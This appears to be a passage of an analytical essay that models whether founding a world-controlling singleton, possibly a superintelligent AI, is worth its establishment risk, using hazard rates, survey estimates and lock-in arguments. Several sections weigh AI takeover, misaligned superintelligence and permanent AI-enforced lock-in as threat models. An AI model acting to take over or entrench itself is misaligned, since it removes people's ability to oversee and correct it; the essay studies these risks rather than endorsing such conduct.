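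It is also hard to say how much to subtract from the baseline. MichaelA could not tell whether Ord's 1 in 10 includes people deliberately misusing AI, well-meaning systems making catastrophic mistakes, or AI upsetting the balance between nuclear powers. Those dangers could exist without a superintelligent singleton, so they should stay in the baseline. The risk that language models will help malicious people make pathogens, which Ord raised in 2024, should stay for the same reason. Subtracting the entire 1 in 10 might therefore remove too much.

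The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey from May and June 2026, gives some idea of how much this subtraction matters. The survey covered catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which is far less severe than extinction. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this size by 2100, and a 15% chance of one from any cause. The median share attributed to AI was about two-thirds with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Some respondents thought AI would become so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. If they are right, no clean subtraction is possible.

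### Risks that recur and risks that pass

These estimates each cover a single period of about a century. Using one of them as a hazard rate for ten centuries requires assuming that the risk is the same in every century. Ord evidently doesn't think it is, because in *The Precipice* he gives humanity about an even chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, and a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century would make that chance zero.

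The difference is large even without AI risk. Suppose Ord's non-AI risk is 9.1% in the first century, and a singleton founded today would immediately reduce the hazard to 0.01%. The result depends on how much of the 9.1% recurs after the first century.

| After the first century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries, gamble declined | Chance of surviving 100 centuries, gamble declined | Break-even horizon |
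|---|---|---|---|
| All of it recurs | 40% | 0.01% | 1.2 centuries |
| Engineered pandemics end, the rest recurs | 55% | 0.3% | 1.2 centuries |
| Engineered pandemics, "other" and unforeseen risks end | 89% | 66% | 5.6 centuries |
| Only 0.01% per century remains | 91% | 90% | never |

The world that takes the gamble has a 90% chance of surviving ten centuries and an 89% chance of surviving a hundred. In the last row, its chance of survival never catches up with the other world's, because it took a 10% risk to avoid one of about 9%, and after that the two worlds are equally safe. The horizons in the first two rows are short because the first century's risk alone nearly offsets the establishment risk. If the establishment risk were 20%, those horizons would be 2.4 and 3.3 centuries, and the third row's would rise to about 44.

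One response is to ask which dangerous transitions lie ahead and how likely humanity is to get through each one, instead of thinking in centuries. Suppose there is only one such transition, it carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, and nobody knows when it will come. After one century without the transition, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 3 chance that it comes in the next century. If it still hasn't come, the chance for the following century is 1 in 4, then 1 in 5, and so on.

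The risk of catastrophe in the coming century is then half of 1 in 3, or 1 in 6, which happens to be Ord's total. If that risk were the same every century, humanity would have a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries. In this example the chance is 58%, and it never drops below 50%, however long the period. Yet no one could name a century by which the danger would certainly be over. Someone who reasons century by century might conclude that the risk will stay high indefinitely, when only the date of a single event is uncertain.

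Nuclear weapons are an obvious counterexample. The world got through the transition of their invention, but the weapons stayed, and the danger has since risen and fallen with politics and the size of the arsenals. The combined stockpile peaked at more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, fell to about 12,500 by 2023, and may now grow again. New technologies could likewise each leave behind a danger that adds to the total. A danger passes for good only if something ends the exposure, such as a reliable defence or an authority that can enforce a ban.

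The risk from engineered pandemics could fade or persist. Ord is hopeful about sequencing methods that can spot unknown pathogens early, and about better ventilation and germicidal light, which would protect people against many diseases. These technologies help defenders much more than attackers, so the worst danger might last only until they are widespread. But knowledge of how to make a pathogen does not go away, and governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic even after Covid. Biologists also keep finding new possible threats. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that in 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to research aimed at creating "mirror bacteria", built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, because animals and plants might have no immunity to them.

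The forecasters also seem to have disagreed about whether AI risk passes. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked them to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that the median AI expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and 7% by 2200, which is roughly what one would expect if the danger were concentrated around the AI's arrival. The median superforecaster gave 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, which looks more like a risk that persists. The survey was small and didn't define extinction in detail, so these medians are only weak evidence of how the forecasters were thinking.

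With Ord's numbers, the break-even time depends most on whether we classify unforeseen risks, the vaguest category, as temporary or ongoing. If engineered pandemics and the "other" risks pass after a century but unforeseen risks stay at 1 in 30 per century, the gamble in the base case still breaks even after about 1.4 centuries. If unforeseen risks end as well, it takes 5.6 centuries. Unforeseen risks are also the hardest to declare finished, because as long as people keep inventing things, there will be new risks nobody has thought of.

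## When the hazard changes over time or is unknown

A singleton is worth most if the danger it removes would otherwise last forever. If the world would eventually have become equally safe without one, the singleton only protects the centuries until then. Two people who agree on how dangerous this century is can therefore disagree about whether to take the gamble, because one expects the danger to last three centuries and the other three hundred.

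### The excess-hazard rule

Suppose the hazard without a singleton varies, and write λ0(t) for its value at time t. At some time T it falls to λ1, the same residual hazard a singleton would have achieved, and stays there. Until then, a world without a singleton faces an excess hazard of λ0(t) − λ1. Adding up the excess from now until T gives

E = ∫₀^T [λ0(t) − λ1] dt.

The world that declines the gamble reaches T with probability e^(−λ1·T − E). The world that takes it gets there with probability (1 − p)·e^(−λ1·T). After T both face the same hazard, so whichever is ahead at T stays ahead. The gamble is better when 1 − p > e^(−E), and the break-even risk is

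p* = 1 − e^(−E).

In the base case, if the hazard falls after three centuries, E = 3 × 0.0099 = 0.0297, so the break-even risk is about 2.9%. If the hazard never fell, the break-even risk would be 99% under the duration test. The fall therefore makes the 10% establishment risk, which would otherwise be easily acceptable, more than three times too high. If the hazard were 5% per century for those three centuries, the break-even risk would be about 14%, and the gamble would again be worth taking.

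The rule is exact if the goal is to survive to any date after T. The duration test gives a very slightly different answer, because worlds that end before T still live through some centuries first. If the hazard is constant until T, the exact threshold for expected duration is

p* = (1 − λ1/λ0)·(1 − e^(−λ0·T)).

This is the threshold for a hazard that never falls, multiplied by the probability that catastrophe strikes before T. The table uses this formula, with a residual hazard of 0.01% per century.

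| Hazard before the fall, per century | Falls after 1 century | After 3 | After 10 | After 50 | Never falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 4.4% | 90% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 9.4% | 39% | 99% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 13.9% | 39% | 92% | 99.8% |

With the other inputs at their base-case values, the hazard must last at least 10.6 centuries, the break-even horizon, to justify a 10% establishment risk.

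A real hazard would probably fall gradually. The rule still works, because only the total excess matters. The break-even risk would be 1.4% if the base case's excess halved every century, and 13% if it halved every ten centuries.

How far the hazard falls matters much more. Suppose that after three centuries it drops from 1% per century to 0.1%, which is still ten times the residual hazard under a singleton. A world without a singleton could then expect to last about a thousand centuries, compared with ten thousand for a world with one, and the break-even risk under the duration test would be 90% rather than 2.9%. If the hazard instead fell to 0.001% without a singleton, while a singleton could never get it below 0.01%, the gamble would shorten humanity's expected future even if founding the singleton carried no risk.

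The hazard could also rise. If it doubled to 2% per century after three centuries, the gamble would break even after 6.8 centuries instead of 10.6.

### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many civilisations invent technologies that could destroy them, and that some learn to limit those technologies in time while others perish. He called this stage the "time of perils". *High risk, low reward* defines the time of perils hypothesis as the claim that existential risk will stay high for several centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives.

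Thorstad examines the hypothesis because many people believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. These beliefs conflict in the Simple Model, because a high constant risk leaves little future to save. They are compatible if the high risk is temporary and a long, safe future follows it.

His model has N perilous centuries, each with risk r, followed by a lower risk r_l in every century after that. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

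f·v·[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r·(1 − r)^(N−1)·V_safe,

where V_safe = v(1 − r_l)/r_l is the value of a future that begins at the lower risk. The part before the plus sign is the gain during the perilous centuries, which is always less than fv. The rest is the extra chance of reaching the safe era, multiplied by what that era is worth. It shrinks quickly as N grows, because humanity has to survive all the other perilous centuries as well.

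The table below recomputes Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in this century's risk, with a 20% risk in each perilous century. The last column applies his model to the singleton gamble. It gives the largest establishment risk worth accepting for a singleton that would immediately lower the risk to 0.01% per century, if the risk would otherwise fall to that level after N centuries.

| Perilous centuries (N) | Value of the cut, later risk 1% | Value of the cut, later risk 0.1% | Value of the cut, later risk 0.01% | Break-even risk for the singleton |
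|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6v | 16.0v | 160v | 36% |
| 5 | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v | 67% |
| 10 | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v | 89% |
| 20 | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3.0v | 99% |
| 50 | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | above 99.9% |

The values of the cut match the table in Thorstad's 2022 paper but contradict a sentence in its text. Thorstad writes that with two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, the cut is worth 160 centuries of human life. The formula gives 16 centuries for that risk, and 160 for a later risk of 0.01%. The later version of the paper repeats the error.

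A longer time of perils makes the cut less valuable and the singleton more valuable. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying each day for a weekend with someone who faces it each day for a year. The first person should try hard to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do about today's risk, so they might as well enjoy the time they have. But the second person would have an excellent reason to accept a very dangerous operation that ended the daily risk for good. So Thorstad's conclusion that small reductions in risk are worth little in a persistently dangerous world doesn't apply to the singleton.

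### Would the danger pass without a singleton?

The pessimists' own reasoning gives some grounds to doubt that existential risk will fall. They think risk is high because people have invented technologies of unprecedented destructive power. Thorstad points out that future technologies will probably be more powerful still, which suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain what will reduce it.

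Sagan's answer was wisdom, which Ord develops by treating humanity as an adolescent that could acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains why these virtues should grow quickly or how they would reduce the risk by a large enough factor. He estimates the effect of unity by noting that some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's population. If all countries merged into a single actor, it would care for at most twenty times as many people as one of these countries does now, so he says reducing existential risk would be at most twenty times as important to it.

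That argument covers only how much more a united world would care about survival, and leaves out the arms races that unity would end. It is therefore incomplete as a case against singletons, though it seems to count against them too because a singleton is as united as a world can be.

Other people expect safety to come from settling space, because a disaster on one planet would not reach the others. This works well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but those make up a tiny part of the estimated risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth, or that people able to infect everyone on Earth could not get the pathogen to Mars. Settlements around distant stars would be safer, since nothing can travel between them faster than light and they might have years of warning, but they are many millennia away. At 1% per century,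 waiting fifty centuries would raise the break-even risk to 39%.

### The argument from growth

Thorstad regards an argument from economics as one of the best arguments for the time of perils. Some economists believe that pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once it is rich enough to care more about clean air than extra income. On a graph, this pattern forms an upside-down U called a Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that existential risk could follow a similar curve.

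In their model, technology A sets the most that civilisation could consume. A planner chooses the fraction x that it actually consumes and gives up the rest for the sake of safety, for example by banning a risky production method or paying for pandemic detection. Consumption is therefore A·x, and the hazard rate is

λ = k·A^α·x^β,

where k, α and β are positive constants. If x stays the same, better technology makes the world more dangerous. The model also assumes that β is greater than both α and 1. If β is greater than α, a society that holds its consumption steady and devotes all further growth to safety can bring the hazard down. If that were impossible, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero.

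At first the planner gives up no consumption, because people are poor enough that extra consumption matters a lot. As they get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare, while their future becomes more valuable. Eventually the planner starts to sacrifice consumption to protect that future, and the hazard begins to fall.

Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually shrinks exponentially, the total hazard over all time is finite, and humanity has some chance of never suffering a human-made catastrophe. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, too slowly to keep the total finite. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, in line with standard macroeconomic estimates.

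A simulation of the model starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In it, the hazard is about 0.1% per year today, peaks around the middle of this century and then declines. The probability of never suffering a human-made catastrophe from today onwards is about 65%. The planner needs no special concern for distant generations to achieve this, since the simulation discounts future welfare by 2% a year.

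The model leaves out natural risks, which can be the same with or without a singleton. Under the excess-hazard rule, a singleton that immediately removed all human-made hazard would be worth founding at any establishment risk below 35%. A gamble with a 10% establishment risk could therefore be worthwhile even if growth does end the perils. The threshold is this high because the simulated hazard starts at about 10% per century, ten times the base case, and in the long run halves only about every 170 years. If the hazard were a tenth as high throughout, the break-even risk would be about 4%.

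These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the parameters so that today's hazard would match a well-known figure from the economist Nicholas Stern and the turning point would come at about year 100. The model therefore gives a reason why hazard might peak, but no independent evidence about when.

The model gives a reason to doubt that halting technology would be a safe alternative to a singleton. A world that stops at today's level of technology keeps today's hazard forever, and any constant hazard above zero eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine resetting the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the reset were repeated enough times, they would presumably fail to survive one. A ten-year leap forward in technology raises the chance of long-run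 survival in the simulation by about 0.7 percentage points, because the world skips ten dangerous years. But if the danger comes from inventing new technologies rather than having them, the effect of faster progress is ambiguous. In a December 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

### Who is the planner?

Thorstad criticized an earlier version of this argument, which Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. In that version, the hazard rose with consumption. Thorstad objected that most of the estimated risk comes from AI and engineered pathogens, which become more dangerous as technology advances, whether or not people consume more. The 2024 model makes the hazard depend directly on technology, and its authors believe it withstands his criticism.

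I think they have answered only part of it. Thorstad also argued that more work on safety does not always produce more safety, because safety technologies can be dangerous themselves. A system for deflecting asteroids could also send one towards Earth, and Ord has argued against developing such systems for this reason. In the 2024 model, by contrast, giving up more consumption always lowers the hazard. Even in the 2020 paper, catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and the returns to safety research diminish rapidly.

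The assumption of optimal policy is a bigger problem for the singleton comparison. The model's planner decides for the whole of civilisation, which nobody can do in a world of many powers. Each country would also prefer to leave the cost of safety to the others, because safety is a global public good that benefits every country when one pays for it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their result, and they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that present policy is far from optimal.

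A comment on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* makes the objection more specific by arguing that countries spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and may do so however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also makes the curve conditional on there being no obstacles, such as a lack of coordination.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) is more favourable. It reports that standard economic models predict a shift towards safety as societies get richer, and that these models seem consistent with the data. That is some evidence that people spend more on safety as their wealth grows. But people can pay for safer cars or cleaner rivers without a hostile power's agreement, while ending an arms race requires it. The growth argument is therefore more convincing for dangers that one country can reduce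 by itself than for those a singleton is supposed to remove.

A single planner might also get the policy wrong. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes an AI whose values become fixed before anyone realises that growing consumption adds to existential risk. Such an AI might underestimate the danger and fail to reduce it.

### If AI ends the perils

Thorstad leaves aside one argument for the time of perils, which he attributes to Bostrom. This argument holds that AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity capable of managing existential risks. He says the argument raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper.

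That argument is the case for a singleton, so Thorstad's objections concern only whether the danger would pass without one. If they are right, the baseline hazard lasts longer and the gamble looks better, but they provide no evidence that a singleton would work.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities broke the AI version of the argument into 18 premises, including that aligned AI would be capable enough to deal with the other existential risks and would keep them under control indefinitely. It concluded that a low credence in the whole argument was reasonable because so many of the premises are uncertain. However, it assigned them no probabilities and said that some might not be necessary. Several have no bearing on whether the hazard will fall, such as the claim that the present risk from AI is high, or the moral view that a future's value depends on its total welfare. The probability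 that AI would make the world safe could therefore be much higher than the probability that all 18 premises are true.

Rethink Priorities also quotes Shulman, who is far more optimistic. He thinks existential risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI. He puts the chance of reaching such a robust state above 50%.

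The singleton comparison depends on whether this safety would come from one AI system or many. If many systems under different owners would keep one another in check, risk would fall without the gamble, which lowers λ0. If the safety requires one system with no rivals, risk would fall only with the gamble. Lowering λ0 in this second case would make the singleton look unnecessary by assuming that one already exists.

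### When nobody knows the hazard

Even if the hazard is constant, people are uncertain about its value. Using the average of the possible values gives the wrong answer under the duration test.

Suppose the baseline hazard is equally likely to be 1.99% or 0.01% per century, so that its mean is 1%, as in the base case. A world without a singleton lasts about 50 centuries on average at 1.99% and 10,000 at 0.01%. The expected duration is the average of these, about 5,025 centuries, compared with 100 if the hazard were known to be 1%. The break-even risk therefore falls from 99% to about 50%.

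The correct calculation averages 1/λ0, not λ0:

p* = 1 − λ1 × (average of 1/λ0).

The safe possibility contributes nearly all the expected centuries in this average. In that case a singleton brings no benefit, so the risk of establishing one is a pure loss.

Uncertainty makes much less difference over short periods. With a 10% establishment risk, the gamble's chance of survival overtakes the alternative's after 11.3 centuries, compared with 10.6 when the hazard is known. But if the establishment risk is above 50%, the gamble never overtakes the alternative, because there is an even chance that the world was safe all along.

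The effect grows over time because longer survival is stronger evidence of a low hazard. A world with a hazard of 1.99% will probably be gone after a hundred centuries, so a world that is still there is probably one of the safe ones. Someone alive then, with no other information, should estimate the hazard at about 0.25% per century. After two hundred centuries, the estimate would be about 0.05%. The world has not become safer, but the calculation gives the same result as if the hazard had been falling. The excess-hazard rule gives the same answer, since the total excess approaches 0.693, which corresponds to a break-even risk of 50%.

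The economist Martin Weitzman found the same pattern in discount rates, which reduce the weight of later benefits. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year, the average weight on a benefit 200 years away corresponds to a rate of about 1.35%, rather than the 3% midpoint. At 5%, the benefit has almost no weight, so the average depends almost entirely on the 1% case. Over longer periods, the effective rate approaches the lowest possible rate. The mathematics is identical because the probability of survival and the discount weight both shrink exponentially.

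This works only if the uncertainty is about a lasting feature of the world. If each century's hazard were drawn independently, with equal chances of 1.99% and 0.01%, the hazard would average out to 1% per century, and the break-even risk would stay at about 99%.

The break-even risk also depends on how low the baseline hazard might be. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 1.9% or 0.1%. The mean is still 1%, but the break-even risk is 95%, because even at 0.1% the world would be ten times as dangerous as one with a singleton. The break-even risk falls to 50% only if there is a serious chance that a world of many powers would become as safe as one with a successful singleton, and nobody has much evidence about risks that small.

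If there is such a chance, let w be the probability that humanity would reach the singleton's level of safety without founding one. The break-even risk is then at most about 1 − w. Shulman's estimate of more than 50% would put the break-even risk below 50%, and Ord's even chance of avoiding existential catastrophe altogether would put it at about 50%. But both estimates include futures in which AI makes the world safe. If half of Ord's even chance depended on a singleton, w would be 25%, and the break-even risk would rise to about 75%.

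## Estimating the establishment risk and the hazard that remains

The base case sets the establishment risk, p, at 10% without specifying what might go wrong. Rival powers could go to war to prevent the founding. A superintelligent singleton could be misaligned, with goals its makers never intended. Or a few people could capture a singleton meant for everyone and rule through it permanently. Estimating p means estimating the probability of each of these dangers and combining them.

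### Building p from its parts

The founding succeeds only if it avoids every danger. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances of existential catastrophe from war, misalignment and capture, then

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃).

Invented figures of 2%, 6% and 2.3% give the base case's 10%.

The formula is exact if each probability is conditional on the founding having survived the earlier dangers. The 6% would then be the chance of misalignment in a world that war has not ruined. But people usually estimate each danger separately, and multiplying those estimates is correct only if the dangers are independent.

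The dangers probably aren't independent, since haste makes several of them worse at once. Suppose the founding is equally likely to be rushed or careful, and each of three dangers has a 40% chance of causing catastrophe in a rushed founding and no chance in a careful one. Each danger then has a 20% chance overall, and the formula, which assumes independence, gives a total of 49%. The true total is 39%, because the dangers all fall in rushed foundings, where they overlap more often, and a founding ruined by several dangers counts only once. Calculating p separately for each kind of founding and then averaging the results avoids this error.

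The error is small when the risks are small. No matter how the dangers depend on one another, p must lie between the largest single risk and the sum of the risks. That range is 6% to 10.3% for the invented figures, and 20% to 60% for three dangers of 20% each.

Misalignment and capture also tend to exclude each other, because a small group can rule through a superintelligence only if the machine does what the group wants. If misalignment has a 50% chance, and a small group captures 20% of aligned singletons, p is 60%. Solving alignment completely would lower p to 20%, a drop of 40 percentage points rather than 50, because some of the worlds saved from misalignment would be captured by a small group.

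An attempt could also fail harmlessly and leave the world with many powers. The economist Bryan Caplan thought something like this was likely. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he called it highly implausible that the first country to achieve a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could keep it to itself for long enough to remake world politics. The possibility of harmless failure lowers the chance of success without changing the risk of catastrophe. If f is the chance of a harmless failure, both break-even tests still work with p/(1 − f) in place of p. A 10% risk of catastrophe with a 50% chance of harmless failure counts as a 20% risk, and the break-even horizon in the base case rises from 10.6 centuries to 22.5.

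### What experts have estimated

Most published estimates concern AI in general. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its latest survey, answered in December 2024 and published in September 2026, asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article in Portfolio, reports a median answer of 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and a mean of 18.3%.

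The answers varied widely around the median. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher. AI Impacts received replies from only about a tenth of the researchers it contacted. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

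People who work on AI safety give higher numbers. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* polled 59 people before a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

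People who think AI is fairly safe rarely make a career of AI safety, so we would expect high estimates from those who do, whatever the true risk. The same selection happens among the public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard already gave a median answer of about 50% to a version of the AI Impacts question before the event began.

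Definitions also vary, so two identical figures can describe very different risks. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a 10% estimate from more than 270 experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, but that estimate was for AI causing over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses in the next five years if nobody introduces more safeguards. A million deaths would be a terrible disaster, but far short of an existential catastrophe.

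Another approach is to look at how often comparable events have ended in disaster. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects such comparisons for superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas). These comparisons give a chance of human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The comparison to the arrival of humans, after which many large animals soon went extinct, is more worrying than most of the others.

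Some of these comparisons give a risk per year and others a risk per event. A founding happens once, so p should be a risk per event. Freitas-Groff estimates such a risk by counting past inventions that looked threatening but did not cause human extinction. The estimated risk from the next threatening invention is 0.6% to 6.3%, depending on which inventions are counted. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the starting assumption, because the record contains no human extinctions.

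### Why these are not estimates of p

The AI Impacts question covers every way AI could ruin the future, including through many competing systems with no singleton. It also covers futures in which nobody builds a superintelligence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will build one, and that AI is an existential danger only if they do. An answer of 10% then implies a 20% risk from building it. A commenter on Hanania's post adds that some optimists may be assuming governments will ban or restrict the technology. If so, their low estimates don't show that building superintelligence would be low-risk.

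The term "disempowerment" also causes problems. A respondent could reasonably apply "permanent disempowerment" to rule by a kind and competent superintelligent singleton, since people would no longer be in charge of the world, but the singleton comparison counts that outcome as success. One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad".

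The distinction can change an estimate severalfold. In the comments on the safety leaders' survey, a user named Buck gives a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years. He mostly agrees with Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks such a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Together these figures imply an extinction risk of about 9%. The risk of existential catastrophe could be from 9% to 35%, depending on how often a takeover without extinction would still permanently ruin the future.

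A survey about AI can also miss the political dangers of founding a singleton. Of the 59 safety leaders, 43 wanted more effort to prevent people from using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the 59 leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI. They were judging where extra effort would help most, not which danger is greater, but they evidently think the risk of such a takeover should be estimated separately.

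All these numbers also depend on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date researchers gave moved by more than 69 years when surveys asked about machines doing all human labour instead of machines matching people at most professions. There is no reason to expect answers about catastrophe to depend less on wording.

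### The excess over the multipolar route

Even a perfect estimate of p would not settle the comparison if declining the gamble carries q, the one-time risk from rival developers' superintelligence. What then matters is the excess risk of the singleton route:

1 − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q)/(1 − q).

If the singleton route carries a 10% risk and the multipolar route 7%, the excess risk is 0.03/0.93, or about 3.2%. This is slightly more than three percentage points because only 93% of the multipolar worlds survive their own transition. With the base case's hazards, the break-even horizon falls from 10.6 centuries to about 3.3. At higher risks, simple subtraction greatly understates the excess. If the singleton route carries a 60% risk and the multipolar route 50%, the excess is 20% rather than 10%, and the gamble takes 22.5 centuries to break even.

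The excess, p minus q, is a small difference between two uncertain numbers, so modest errors in either can change it greatly. If p stays at 10% and q is 4%, the gamble breaks even after 6.5 centuries. If q is 9%, it takes 1.1 centuries, and if q is 12%, the singleton route is safer from the start. Under the duration test, q hardly matters, since raising it from zero to 7% moves the break-even risk only from 99% to 99.07%.

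Either route could be more dangerous. Rival developers have less time to test their systems, and each additional developer is another chance for something to go wrong. If seven developers each had an independent 1% chance of building a machine that took over the world, the total risk would be 6.8%. But well-behaved machines belonging to the other six might stop the bad one, whereas a singleton has no rivals to stop it. The case for the singleton therefore needs an argument that competition adds more risk by making accidents more likely than it removes by making them easier to contain.

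Forecasters could estimate the excess more directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe with rapid progress and a 2% chance with slow progress, which makes the excess risk of rapid progress about 8.2%. That figure doesn't measure the risk from singletons, but the institute could use the same method to do so, by asking each expert for the risk if one project founds a singleton and the risk if several powers reach superintelligence at about the same time. An expert who is too pessimistic about AI in general would probably give answers that are both too high, so comparing them could be more reliable than using either one alone.

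### Splitting the residual hazard

With the residual hazard written as s + b and the baseline hazard as m + b, the break-even risk under the duration test becomes

p* = 1 − (s + b)/(m + b) = (m − s)/(m + b).

One possible split of the base case sets the removable hazard, m, at 0.99% per century, b at 0.01% and s at zero. The table keeps m fixed and varies b and s. The horizons assume a 10% establishment risk.

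| Background risk (b), per century | Singleton's own hazard (s), per century | Break-even horizon | Break-even risk, expected duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 | 10.6 centuries | 99% |
| 1% | 0 | 10.6 centuries | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 21.5 centuries | 49% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 21.5 centuries | 25% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 117 centuries | 9% |

Raising b to 1% or raising s to 0.5% cuts the break-even risk to about half, but only raising s changes the horizon, because b cancels out of the survival test. The two worlds' survival curves cross at the same date whether b is 0.01% or 1%, but the higher b lowers each world's chance of surviving to that date from 90% to 81%.

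The formula for the break-even risk also gives the limit on the remaining hazard, s, below which a singleton is still worth founding. At a 10% establishment risk, the gamble passes the duration test in the base case if s is below 0.89% per century.

Natural disasters are far too rare to make the background risk b as high as 1%. A risk of that size would have to come from a human-made threat that even a world government could not prevent, such as engineered diseases that are easy to make and hard to stop. The more likely someone thinks such a threat is, the smaller the benefit of a singleton under the duration test.

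### The case for a very small s

A singleton might last longer than past governments, all of which eventually changed or fell. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI could remove the usual causes of change and collapse, and that it would make it possible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

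First, an institution would have to preserve its goals. Written documents preserve only a little of what the writers meant, but an institution could store entire digital minds and ask them how to handle new situations. Copying protects these records well. If each of three copies has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of an error at a given position, the chance that two are wrong there is about 3 in a million, and each extra pair of copies makes it much smaller. Keeping copies in many places protects against fires and earthquakes.

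The institution would also have to keep acting on those goals. Human officials die, and their successors often want something else. AI systems could replace human officials, but their values might gradually change as they learned new things. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest restarting a system in its original state for important decisions, or taking a majority vote among systems with different experiences. An extremely cautious institution could even halt philosophy and technological progress so that nothing new tested its values.

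Finally, the institution would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. If it already dominated the world, it could build loyal machines in far greater numbers than its opponents and watch everyone closely enough to stop them making weapons of mass destruction. The main remaining threats would be alien civilisations and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources.

*AGI and Lock-in* presents the first and last parts of this argument as solid, and the claim that AI systems would keep the right goals as less certain. If the whole argument is correct, s could be far lower than anything in human experience. An institution with a 90% chance of lasting a million years would have a hazard of about 0.001% per century, a tenth of the base case's residual hazard.

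But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such stability is feasible, not that it is likely, and a stable institution could just as easily preserve terrible values. In that case, the catastrophe would have happened at the founding and would belong in p. So their argument supports a low s only for singletons that start out well, and it makes starting out well much more important. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of its author's own case for the importance of this century, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

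### The case for a large s

In his chapter, Caplan explains how a world government could go wrong after a good start. He argues that totalitarianism in the Soviet Union and China ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep doing what it required. The regimes were very secure under Stalin and Mao, even during famines that killed millions. But later leaders could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system.

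A totalitarian state can shut out such influences, as North Korea does, but then it falls behind its neighbours and may eventually lose to one of them. A world government has no neighbours, so it could stagnate indefinitely, and its leaders would have no evidence that a better way of life was possible. Caplan adds that technology might solve the problem of succession, through brain scans that expose secret sceptics within the ruling party or medicine that keeps the dictator alive.

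The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, makes the same point about the lack of rivals, but estimates that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of a world government's founding is far below 50%. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people who suffer under a world government cannot move to another country. Emigration gives people an escape and also serves as a warning to the government they leave.

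Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin democratically. He worried about what it would become once no free country remained outside it.

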